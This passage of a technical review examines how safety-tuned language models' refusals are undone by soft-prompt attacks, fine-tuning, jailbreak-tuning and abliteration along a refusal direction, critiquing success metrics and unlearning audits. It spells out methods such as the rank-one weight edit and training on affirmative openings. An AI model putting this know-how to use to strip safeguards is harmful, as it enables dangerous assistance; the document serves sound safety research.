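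Ordinary prompt tuning on the same 200 requests, using target responses and a cross-entropy loss, did less well. Models complied with an average of 5.0% and 6.8% of harmful requests on the two benchmarks, and the general quality of their answers fell. Training meant to strengthen refusals can also weaken them on unfamiliar input. When adversarial suffixes were added to harmful requests, Llama-2-chat complied with 27% of the requests with the tuned soft prompt and none with the original written prompt.

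The results on harmless requests are more relevant to undoing refusals, because there the soft prompt lowered the refusal reading and the model answered questions it had been refusing. Llama-2-chat's refusals fell from 19% to 5%. But without any safety prompt the model refused only 1% of the same requests, so the soft prompt mostly undid refusals that the written prompt had caused. Refusals that training put into the weights may be harder to undo. Zheng and colleagues recognise that someone could use their method to reduce refusals of harmful requests, but the results above come from soft prompts trained to make the model safer.

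Two papers from 2026 also use learned vectors as safeguards. *The Safety Operator* starts from a written safety instruction and trains its embeddings to shift activations across several layers on harmful requests, with a penalty for shifts on harmless ones. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* adjusts the embeddings of each request separately, using a moderation system's score of the model's answer. It estimates the gradient by making small changes to the embeddings and comparing the scores, without working backwards through the model. The trainer therefore needs a way to feed in vectors but not access to the model's internal calculations.

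The changes in these experiments can be very small. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, every adjusted embedding was still closest to its original vocabulary token, yet the model's answers became safer. Similarly, only 6 of the 24 prompts that Zheng and colleagues trained mapped to text that differed from the original.

None of these experiments took a reading along the refusal direction while a soft prompt trained for compliance was in use. The results for the written suffix and the safeguards suggest that such a soft prompt works by drawing attention away from the request and lowering the reading, but this is an inference. The soft prompt could instead make an agreeable opening more likely in some other way and leave the reading high. Anyone with the weights could check by comparing the readings on the same refused requests with and without the soft prompt.

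## How far soft prompts restore refused behaviour, and with how much data

In published tests, soft prompts have made safety-tuned models comply with most of the harmful requests they normally refuse, including requests not used to train the soft prompts. These tests used open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters. The success rates depend heavily on what researchers counted as success, and few researchers checked whether the answers were correct.

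### The experiment on Llama 2

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Schwinn and colleagues, which used about 520 harmful requests and four models with 7 billion weights each. The chat version of Llama 2 is the best test of whether soft prompts undo refusals, because Meta trained it to refuse. Vicuna is also a chat model. The other two are less informative, because Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model with no refusal training to undo, and LlamaGuard is a classifier built to label text as safe or unsafe.

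The soft prompts had one, five or twenty vectors and came after the request, so the limits that Petrov and colleagues proved for prefixes don't apply to them. Training used the cross-entropy loss on only an opening that accepted and restated the request, so the rest of the answer had to come from the model.

Schwinn and colleagues trained both individual and universal soft prompts. They tested the universal prompts first on the requests used to train them, and then on new requests after training on either half or a quarter of the requests. Training on a quarter used 130 requests and left about 390 for testing. The table gives the share of requests Llama 2 complied with.

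| Soft prompt | What counts as success | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Any check during training | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Individual | First agreeable response only | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Universal, tested on its training requests | Any check during training | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Universal, tested on its training requests | Final soft prompt only | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
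| Universal, trained on half, tested on the rest | Any check during training | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Universal, trained on half, tested on the rest | Final soft prompt only | 90.8% | 67.3% | 79.6% |
| Universal, trained on a quarter, tested on the rest | Any check during training | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Universal, trained on a quarter, tested on the rest | Final soft prompt only | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |

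Even by the stricter count, the soft prompts worked on 67% to 90% of the 390 new requests, and on 84% to 86% of them with Vicuna. These results matter most because a soft prompt that had only memorised the 130 training openings would have failed on new requests. Training must have found something that refusals of different requests have in common.

More vectors didn't reliably help on new requests. Twenty vectors reached 95.6% when the training and test requests were the same, but only 66.9% on new requests after training on a quarter of the set. Overfitting could explain that drop, but with five vectors, training on half the requests gave a much lower rate than training on a quarter. Swings that large in both directions suggest that chance strongly affected the final soft prompt.

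### Any success or only the last

Schwinn and colleagues had the model answer each request about twenty times during training, each time with the current version of the soft prompt. Their cumulative success rate counts a request as a success if any of those answers complied. Their stricter rate for universal soft prompts counts only the answers given with the last version.

The two rates can differ widely. If each of twenty versions independently had a 20% chance of working on a given request, the final version would succeed on 20% of requests, but at least one version would succeed on 98.8% (1 − 0.8²⁰). Successive versions of a real soft prompt resemble each other, so the gap is smaller in practice. For twenty vectors on new requests, the two rates are still 66.9% and 99.0%.

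The cumulative rate is a reasonable estimate of what a persistent person with a downloaded model could get, assuming they can recognise a good answer, because they can keep every version and try them all. The final rate is closer to what someone would get by training one soft prompt, saving it, and using it on new requests or sharing it.

Schwinn and colleagues found that earlier versions often did better than the final one. A trainer could test every version on a few held-out requests and keep the best, so the rate for a well-chosen universal soft prompt probably lies between the two figures. Readers who see "99%" quoted for soft prompts may want to check which count it comes from.

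### What keyword matching misses

Schwinn and colleagues judged whether a model had complied by searching its response for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry" and "I can't assist". They counted a response with none of these phrases as a success. This rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but it counts nonsense, harmless answers and changes of subject as harmful compliance. It also counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer happens to contain one of the phrases.

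The Mistral results may contain the opposite mistake, counting answers as refusals. Soft prompts on that model mostly stopped at 97.7% and kept failing on the same twelve requests, eleven of which contain the word "illegal". A base model has little reason to refuse these in particular. A plausible explanation is that the list of refusal phrases included "illegal", so answers that repeated the request would have been flagged.

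Because keyword matching is a weak measure, Schwinn and colleagues also scored the responses with a toxicity classifier. Llama 2's responses were significantly more toxic with the soft prompt than without it, and versions of the prompt with a lower training loss produced more toxic responses. Vicuna's toxicity scores hardly changed, although soft prompts succeeded on more than 97% of requests by the cumulative keyword count. Vicuna may already have complied with many of the requests, or its answers may have been harmful in ways the classifier couldn't detect, since the classifier mainly recognises explicit language. Some of the counted successes may also have been harmless.

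Schwinn and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. It fell in all the models under attack, so the responses were not random strings of words. But repetitive text also has low perplexity, and neither measure shows whether instructions would work. They say they didn't check whether the answers were correct or whether the agreeable opening led the model to make more things up.

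The rates are harder to interpret because the soft prompt may not have had to produce the agreeable opening. The appendix describes generating 100 tokens after the request, the soft prompt and the target, which could mean that the model received the opening as input. Qi and colleagues found that the opening of a harmful answer can by itself make a safety-tuned model continue it, so part of the success might be due to the opening.

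### Newer models and a stricter judge

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (October 2026) found lower rates in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. On each of six models, they trained a separate soft prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. They ran every request 20 times and counted it as a success if any response supplied at least part of what it asked for. A language model sorted the responses into safe, unsafe and degenerate (gibberish or unrelated text), and the researchers then read every response labelled unsafe. They also ran the same requests without an attack.

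| Model | No attack | Individual soft prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 58% | +50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 95% | +82 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | +59 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 88% | +32 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | +3 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 70% | −29 |

Soft prompts raised average compliance from 48% to 81%. In the three models that refused most, the increase was 50 to 82 points. SmolLM3 and Mistral rarely refused even without an attack, so their results are almost no evidence about undoing refusals. Mistral complied less often with the soft prompt than without it, a drop that a keyword count would probably have missed. The drop suggests that the added vectors can damage a model's ability to give a coherent answer.

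The 58% on Llama-3.1-8B is well below the 100% that twenty-vector individual soft prompts reached on Llama 2. Llama 3.1 may be more resistant, or the stricter judge may have rejected answers that keyword matching would have accepted. Dubey and colleagues were also comparing soft prompts with their own method, so they had less reason to optimise how the soft prompts were trained.

Soft prompts succeeded much more often in another recent test. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used them to compare several defences and found that unrestricted soft prompts "essentially always succeed against all methods". The successful unrestricted attacks barely altered the length or direction of the original embeddings. The researchers had to limit how many of the numbers in each embedding the attacker could change to see any difference between the defences.

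### How many requests are enough

Claims that soft prompts need "little data" can mean that they need few training requests, that nobody has to supply harmful answers, or that they need little training. A soft prompt can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The best evidence on how many training requests are needed comes from *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a single vector on ten harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. The 7-billion-weight version of Vicuna complied with 96 of the 100, the 13-billion version with 95, Mistral-7B-Instruct with 82, and Llama 2 with 60. A response counted only if it gave a reasonable answer and did not refuse, and the researchers checked a random sample of the successes by hand. They then changed the model file by storing the vector in the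 embedding table as the embedding of an ordinary token.

The Llama 2 result is the most convincing, because the same model complied with none of the 100 requests before the attack. Compliance also rose with the number of vectors, from 65 with two to 68 with three and 88 with five. The Mistral figure is less convincing without a baseline, because *Refuse without Refusal* found that another version of Mistral refused few harmful requests to begin with.

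Yang and colleagues got 88% on Llama 2 with five vectors and ten training requests, while Schwinn and colleagues got 89.0% from the final soft prompt with five vectors and 130 requests. They measured success and trained differently, so the near match is partly luck, but the results don't show that the extra 120 requests were necessary.

Yang and colleagues also tried training on one, three and five requests, but only on the smaller Vicuna model. Compliance fell at first as they added requests, then rose, and was highest at ten. A single example was enough to make the model answer in the style of a pirate on 91 of 100 test questions. Undoing refusals across many subjects therefore seems to take more examples than changing the style of the answers, at least on Vicuna.

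The researchers kept the number of passes through the training set fixed, so the model processed ten times as many examples with ten requests as with one. The lower rates for small sets could therefore reflect too little training rather than too few requests. Results from one or three requests also depend on which requests the researchers pick.

Schwinn and colleagues compared training on half the requests with training on a quarter, but their comparison has a similar flaw. The smaller training set meant fewer updates, which they suspect is why it sometimes did better. *LARGO* (2025) trained a universal suffix on batches of ten requests and tested it on separate ones, but didn't report what happens with fewer. It also turned the learned vectors back into ordinary text, so its results don't show how well a pure soft prompt works.

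No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of training requests for an ordinary soft prompt while keeping everything else the same. A controlled experiment would use the same number of updates for every training set size, repeat each size with several random selections of requests, and test every resulting prompt on the same held-out requests. Ten is the smallest number of training requests that has given good results on several models, but the minimum is unknown.

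### No harmful answers are needed

Training a soft prompt does not require harmful answers. Schwinn et al. and Yang et al. both used affirmative openings as targets. The attacks in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* were trained on only the first 16 tokens of each target response. This fits Qi et al.'s finding that safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer.

Defenders therefore can't count on the scarcity of harmful answers to prevent this kind of training, because writing an opening that merely repeats the question takes no expert knowledge of a dangerous subject. The trainer might still need that knowledge to judge the model's answer.

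Soft prompts can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) adapted four instruction-tuned models to ordinary conversations, using prompt tuning, its variant P-tuning, and two adapter methods including LoRA. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions. Prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to make the models less safe, and did so more often than the adapters. P-tuning had the least consistent effect.

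Llama 3's safety changed little, and Gemma was the only model whose safety fell significantly on average. Across all the methods and models, the average drop was 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, too small to distinguish from chance. Taraghi and colleagues left out adapted models that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, so broken models don't explain the declines. The results show that a company could weaken a model by accident, but each run used about 20,800 conversations, so they aren't evidence that a few harmless examples would do it.

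In Schwinn and colleagues' experiment, individual soft prompts drew an agreeable response after an average of nine updates, far fewer than a search for adversarial text needs. Universal soft prompts took longer to train but still used less computation than the fine-tuning the researchers tried. More training isn't always better, since the final versions gave weaker results.

### Prompt length as a measure of accessibility

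Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposed estimating how accessible a behaviour is in a frozen model by the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to produce it. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is close to what the model already does. If it takes hundreds, the behaviour is further away, and if no number is enough, the model may not be capable of it.

Let *L*(*n*) be the loss on a task after training a soft prompt of *n* vectors, and let *T* be a loss that counts as good enough. The distance to the behaviour is the smallest *n* for which

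*L*(*n*) ≤ *T*

Many tasks have no natural value for *T*. For these, Nordby looks for the length at which adding another vector no longer lowers the loss by a meaningful amount.

A soft prompt of four vectors got small models to repeat a single token almost perfectly. Chess was much harder to elicit. In a model with 70 million weights, the loss on recorded games fell from 2.99 without a soft prompt to 1.11 with 64 vectors and 0.99 with 512, then stopped improving. Even with the best soft prompt, the model rarely produced legal moves. Nordby suspects that the vectors were combining fragments of unrelated abilities to produce text that looked like chess notation. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the model has the skill.

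The experiment closest to undoing refusals used the pretrained and chat fine-tuned versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Nordby trained soft prompts to make the chat version predict ordinary web text as the pretrained version does. Because the web text differed somewhat from TinyLlama's original training data, a soft prompt could lower the loss just by adapting to that text. Nordby therefore trained soft prompts for both versions and compared the results.

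| Vectors | Loss, pretrained | Loss, chat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With a soft prompt of 64 vectors on each version, the gap was 64% smaller than with none. Nordby takes this as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow and that input alone can largely reverse it. But the gap was tiny even without soft prompts, at 0.0245, which means the chat version typically gave the correct next token about 2.4% less probability than the pretrained version did. With soft prompts, the shortfall was about 0.9%.

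Text prediction is also a different behaviour from refusal. The training text contained few formatted dialogues, so training put little pressure on the soft prompt to suppress habits that appear only in chat. In the sample outputs, the chat version with a soft prompt still produced far more dialogue than the pretrained one. It also misbehaved more readily in the role of an assistant, but Nordby gives only examples and no success rate.

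The training used about 15.4 million tokens of text, so the result doesn't show what soft prompts can do with little data. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, and most of the soft prompts were still improving when training stopped. As a result, longer soft prompts sometimes did worse than shorter ones. The measured distance therefore depends on how well the soft prompts were trained as well as on the model.

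### Does the knowledge come from the model or the vectors?

A compliant answer might contain knowledge the model already had, information carried by the soft prompt, or a guess. Researchers rarely grade answers to harmful requests, so these requests are a poor way to tell the three apart. Unlearning experiments are better because they concern a known set of facts, so researchers can recognise a correct answer.

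Schwinn and colleagues tested soft prompts on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They trained the prompts to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening that left out the answer. On 55 quiz questions written with GPT-4, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. With the best soft prompt, the unlearned model reached 30.9%, so the prompt appeared to recover nearly everything that unlearning had removed.

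The comparison favours the soft prompt. The original model had one try at each question, whereas with the soft prompt a question counted as answered if the right keyword appeared after any of 100 training updates. Schwinn and colleagues also counted correct answers found in text read from the model's intermediate layers, which ordinary users never see. The best rate from the model's normal output alone was 25.5%.

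As a control, they also asked the unlearned model each question 100 times with random sampling and no soft prompt. This alone got 27.8% of the answers at least once. Combining random sampling with soft prompts got 38.2%, more than the original model got in one try. Much of the apparent recovery therefore comes from making many attempts, but the soft prompts also raised the average success rate per attempt, from 3.6% with sampling alone to 9.7% with soft prompts that had triggered the agreeable opening.

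A universal soft prompt trained on a quarter of the questions had a 28.6% success rate on the rest, again counting a success from any layer. Longer soft prompts did worse, and the rate fell to 16.7% with twenty vectors. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the agreeable opening.

They repeated the test with facts about fictional authors, which they first taught to Llama 2 and then tried to remove. Soft prompts raised the overlap between the unlearned models' answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score counts shared words, so a fluent answer on the right subject can score higher without containing the right fact.

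Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, object to using soft prompts as evidence in this way. They used the same fictional authors and measured how many vectors it took to make a model produce each answer. If unlearning worked, the unlearned models should have needed more vectors than models that still knew the facts. They also tested a model that had never been trained on the fictional authors, a control that Schwinn and colleagues lacked.

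All the models needed about three vectors. For Llama 2, the average was 3.07 in the model that had never learned the facts, 2.95 in the model that had, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the number of vectors varied so widely between questions that the test could have missed a small difference. An auditor who looked only at these results couldn't tell which models had ever known the facts.

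Chen and colleagues then trained soft prompts to make a model produce random strings of characters, which no model could have known. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten vectors were enough for more than 400. Some runs failed and had to be restarted from different random values, but the model eventually produced all the strings up to those lengths.

A 150-character string stored in one vector holds about 980 bits of information, since each character was one of 94 possibilities and so holds log₂ 94, or about 6.6 bits. This is far more than the answer to a quiz question. The limit may be much higher, because a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits of storage.

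This result also shows that prompt length fails as a measure when the "task" is a single fixed answer. One vector can make a model produce a particular random string, but it would be odd to conclude that the string is natural to the model. Nordby's tasks mostly avoid this problem because the soft prompt has to work on new text.

Chen and colleagues' objection applies fully when the training target contains the answer, as it did in their experiments. Schwinn and colleagues used targets without the answer, so training could not directly encode the name of a character or a village in the vectors. Lucky guesses over many attempts are a more likely source of error there. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Schwinn and colleagues mostly test whether a model will go on to answer, while Chen and colleagues test whether vectors can force a given text.

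The Harry Potter model probably retained much of the knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that it revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they reworded the questions by hand and used a chat format. This is better evidence than either soft-prompt experiment, because a reworded question contains no trained vectors that could supply the answer.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a soft prompt of 256 vectors, trained to make a frozen model behave like a further-trained version of itself on mathematics problems. The soft prompt moved the model's predictions most of the way to those of the trained version, mainly by making it check intermediate results. Written instructions to do the same didn't have this effect. The soft prompt worked mostly because the response tokens attended to it directly, and it did little to change how the model read the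 question. The experiment didn't involve refusals, but it is an example of a soft prompt changing how a model works, since a list of stored answers couldn't produce a general habit of checking.

### Controls that make the results easier to interpret

The most basic control is to test on new requests, as Schwinn and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did, but the new questions must differ enough from the training questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about some fictional authors and tested it on questions about others. The model was older than these fictional authors, so it couldn't have known the answers, yet its score rose significantly. The questions must have contained patterns that gave answers away.

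A model that was never taught the knowledge is a stronger control. If the same training produces the same answers in that model, they aren't evidence that the unlearned model retained the knowledge. Chen and colleagues ran this control with training targets that contained the answers. The missing experiment would use agreeable openings as the targets instead, then subtract the untaught model's rate of correct answers from the unlearned model's rate.

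Researchers can measure how much information a soft prompt could supply by training it to produce arbitrary text, such as Chen and colleagues' random strings. Feng and colleagues propose that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. They calculate that a 100-token text prompt can hold about 1,500 bits. In an earlier unlearning study, prompts of this kind raised a model's score on a four-choice biology test to nearly 55%. Storing the correct choices for 55% of the test's roughly 1,300 questions would take about 1,430 bits, so a 100-token prompt could have held them.

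Feng and colleagues tested whether a prompt with room for the answers actually contains them. They fine-tuned a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology test, then optimized a text prompt on that copy using seven questions. When they gave the prompt to the original model, the original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prompt injected knowledge. But the original model hadn't undergone unlearning, so the prompt may also have helped it use knowledge it already had or choose better among the options.

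The answer format can change the result as much as the attack does. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an unlearned model with an optimized text prompt chose the correct letter on 53.9% of multiple-choice questions. When they checked its written answers, only 26.3% were correct. Someone who wants instructions needs the written answer, so a high multiple-choice score can exaggerate the danger.

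Dubey and colleagues found that adding untrained random noise to a request's embeddings eventually broke refusals on all 100 requests in all six models. Tests of soft prompts therefore also need a random-noise baseline with the same number of tries.

Checking the accuracy of a model's answers on dangerous subjects is hard because it requires an expert and produces text that nobody should publish. A researcher could avoid both problems by teaching a model harmless fictional facts and training it to refuse questions about them. The researcher would then train a soft prompt on unrelated refused requests, using target responses that contain no answers. If the model with this soft prompt stated the facts correctly in its own words, and a copy that had never learned them did not, the soft prompt would have restored access to knowledge in the weights.

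## How fine-tuning removes safeguards

Fine-tuning can use the same loss as prompt tuning, but the trainer adjusts the model's weights instead of vectors in the input. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, start from a safety-tuned model with weights *θ* and a set of requests *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, each paired with a compliant answer *Y*. Leaving out the system prompt, the trainer looks for the change *Δ* that minimises

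−[log *P*(*Y*₁ | *X*₁; *θ* + *Δ*) + … + log *P*(*Y*ₖ | *X*ₖ; *θ* + *Δ*)]

Fine-tuning on a few examples can change how a model responds to other requests, for the same reason that a universal soft prompt can. The training targets are usually whole answers rather than agreeable openings, so fine-tuning can also teach the model what to say.

### What changes in the weights

In the earlier toy case, a soft vector had to outweigh a request's refusal reading of +2. Fine-tuning can change the reading itself. Suppose it comes from a weight matrix *W*, which turns an input *x* into *Wx*, and that *r*·*Wx* = 2, where *r* is the refusal direction. Fine-tuning replaces *W* with *W* + *ΔW*, and the reading becomes

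*r*·*Wx* + *r*·*ΔWx*

If the second term is −3 for this request, the reading is −1 and the model answers. Fine-tuning adds no tokens that have to compete with the request for attention. Because the second term depends on *x*, fine-tuning can lower the reading for some requests and leave it unchanged for others, whereas the shift from a learned prefix has a fixed direction.

In full fine-tuning, the weight change *ΔW* can be any matrix, so a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million trainable numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536 and can change the layer's output in only eight directions. That may be enough to remove safeguards, since a few directions seem to control much of a model's refusal behavior.

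Abliteration needs no gradient descent, because the change can be calculated directly:

*ΔW* = −*r*(*r*ᵀ*W*)

Replacing a weight matrix *W* with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*, where *r* is the unit-length refusal direction, makes the output's component along *r* zero for every input. This is a LoRA update of rank 1, with *B* = −*r* and *A* = *r*ᵀ*W*, which is a single row of numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* finds *r* using only requests, so nobody has to write any answers.

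The same subtraction also works on the activations while the model runs, and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Researchers often call this steering, though some also use the word for changes to the weights. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) used steering to control refusals on sensitive topics without retraining the model.

| Method | What it alters | Gradient training? | Examples needed |
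|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Any or all of the weights | Yes | Requests with compliant answers, or a reward for complying |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | Yes | The same |
| Abliteration of the weights | The part of each matrix's output that lies along the refusal direction | No | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers |
| Steering at run time | Activations only | No | The same as for abliteration |

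A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still recognise them as harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' refusals, but their activations still differed in a readable way between harmful and harmless requests. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did in those experiments.

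### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers. They updated all 7 billion weights of a Llama 2 chat model, but could access GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They tested both on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5.

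Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples removed most of the safeguards in both models, which then complied with many kinds of harmful instruction that weren't in those examples. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train those safeguards. This difference fits the evidence that safety tuning mostly changes how answers begin.

Fine-tuning on ten handwritten examples with no explicitly toxic content also made the models comply with almost any harmful instruction. The examples taught the models to put obedience first. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data weakened refusals too, but less.

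### Jailbreak-tuning

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. They added jailbreak text to each harmful request in the training data, paired the request with a compliant answer, and added the same text to the test requests. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on the harmful examples without the added text, and tried the jailbreaks on models they hadn't fine-tuned.

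The main experiments used 100 harmful examples and covered seven commercial models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Murphy and colleagues ran fewer tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the cost. They measured the results with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader gives 0 for a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 for a specific and convincing one.

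The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored close to the maximum on all seven models. In a separate comparison, the strongest prompt-only jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models tested. Fine-tuning on plain harmful examples was less effective and less consistent. It raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.35, compared with 0.7 or more when an innocuous style instruction was added to each request in the same examples.

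Murphy and colleagues don't know why the added text makes such a difference. One clue is that jailbreaks that worked better on the original models also tended to work better in fine-tuning, though few of them had much effect without it. In the toy model, text that appears in every training example is an easy cue for *ΔW* to respond to, and if the text already lowers the refusal reading, training doesn't have to lower it as far. This may be why the added text helps, but it is speculation, and it doesn't explain why the text sometimes failed to help in smaller models.

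In a side experiment on two open-weight models with about 8 billion weights each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ten harmful examples could almost entirely remove refusals. The rest of the training data was harmless and had only a limited effect when used alone. The effect of the ten examples also depended on the training settings and the added text. Every version had little effect with very light training and a large effect with heavy training, and jailbreak-tuning had its clearest advantage in between. The ten-example result should not be quoted for GPT-4.1 or Claude, because the main experiments on those models used ten times as many harmful examples.

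Fine-tuning usually left general ability intact. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, three of the four OpenAI models scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. GPT-4.1 mini got worse with every kind of fine-tuning. StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so the near-maximum scores show only that the models were willing to answer in detail. All the commercial models in the study are now at least a year and a half old.

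### Abliteration in agents

Most tests of abliteration have used single questions and answers. An agent also has to plan, call software tools and use what they return, so even slight damage from abliteration could make it fail partway through a task. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) found that an agent built on an abliterated Llama 3.1 could still complete harmful tasks.

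In December 2026, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues tested this more broadly in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*. They applied what this report calls abliteration, a weight-level version of refusal steering, to four families of open-weight models with different architectures. Some were dense models, which use every weight for every token, and others were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

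The models refused between 29% and 85% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, before the change and between 0% and 3% afterwards. Their general knowledge, accuracy in calling tools and knowledge of hazardous procedures stayed largely the same. Three of the four families also kept their resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while working contains instructions meant to hijack it. This suggests that the refusal direction has little to do with that resistance, at least in those three families.

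The model that refused only 29% of harmful tasks before abliteration already attempted most of them, so abliteration had far fewer refusals to remove than in the model that refused 85%. A model that attempts a task may still fail at it. *AgentHarm* (2024) counts a response as a refusal only if it contains nothing but a refusal, and an agent that tries a task and fails for technical reasons doesn't count as refusing. The completion rate is therefore more worrying than the refusal rate, and it reached 73% in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

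*Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) got much less consistent results. A lower refusal reading predicted unsafe tool calls in every model. In a random pair of one unsafe call and one safe response, the unsafe call had the lower reading 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But removing the refusal direction raised the share of requests that led to a tool call in some model families and lowered it in others, by roughly 5 to 22 percentage points. After removal, 64% to 78% of the tool calls were unsafe, compared with 61% to 89% before.

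The reading can be a good predictor without being the only cause. *Behavior Beyond Text* suggests that refusal may also depend on other directions, layers or token positions, which removing a single direction wouldn't affect. The two studies also used different models and measures. Siu and colleagues show that abliteration can produce a capable harmful agent in several architectures, but the October results suggest that any given attempt may fail.

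Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal. But the chain of thought isn't dependable protection, because gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model too.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and found no uniform trend in how hard they were to abliterate. It used software that tries many settings and keeps a good one, so abliteration can involve a search even though it uses no gradient descent. Across repeated searches on the same small model, the remaining refusal rate varied with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Two runs could differ by about 26 points through chance alone, which is larger than many of the differences people might try to interpret from a single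 comparison.

People who want an abliterated model can often download one instead of making it. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that in November 2026 the sharing site Hugging Face had over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, some with millions of downloads. The count doesn't measure how well the refusals were removed. The paper also points out that whoever uploads such a model could have made other, hidden changes to it.

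### Removing refusals and adding capability

A fine-tuned model can do better on a test of dangerous capability because it has stopped refusing or because it has learned something. Let *C*₀ be the released model's score, *C*₁ its score once the refusals are gone, and *C*₂ its score after further training in the dangerous subject. The total change is

*C*₂ − *C*₀ = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) + (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published a toolkit for estimating the first difference, which they call the "safety gap". Abliteration can affect only this difference because it adds no knowledge, while fine-tuning can affect both.

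OpenAI studied both before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget that could reach millions of dollars. They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

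They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and the biology version also with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version exceeded the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so relatively little of it was new biological skill. The model remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

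The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Every model scored zero in the simulated networks unless it received hints. Most failures involved general skills, such as managing time or persisting with a promising approach, in which the model had already had extensive training.

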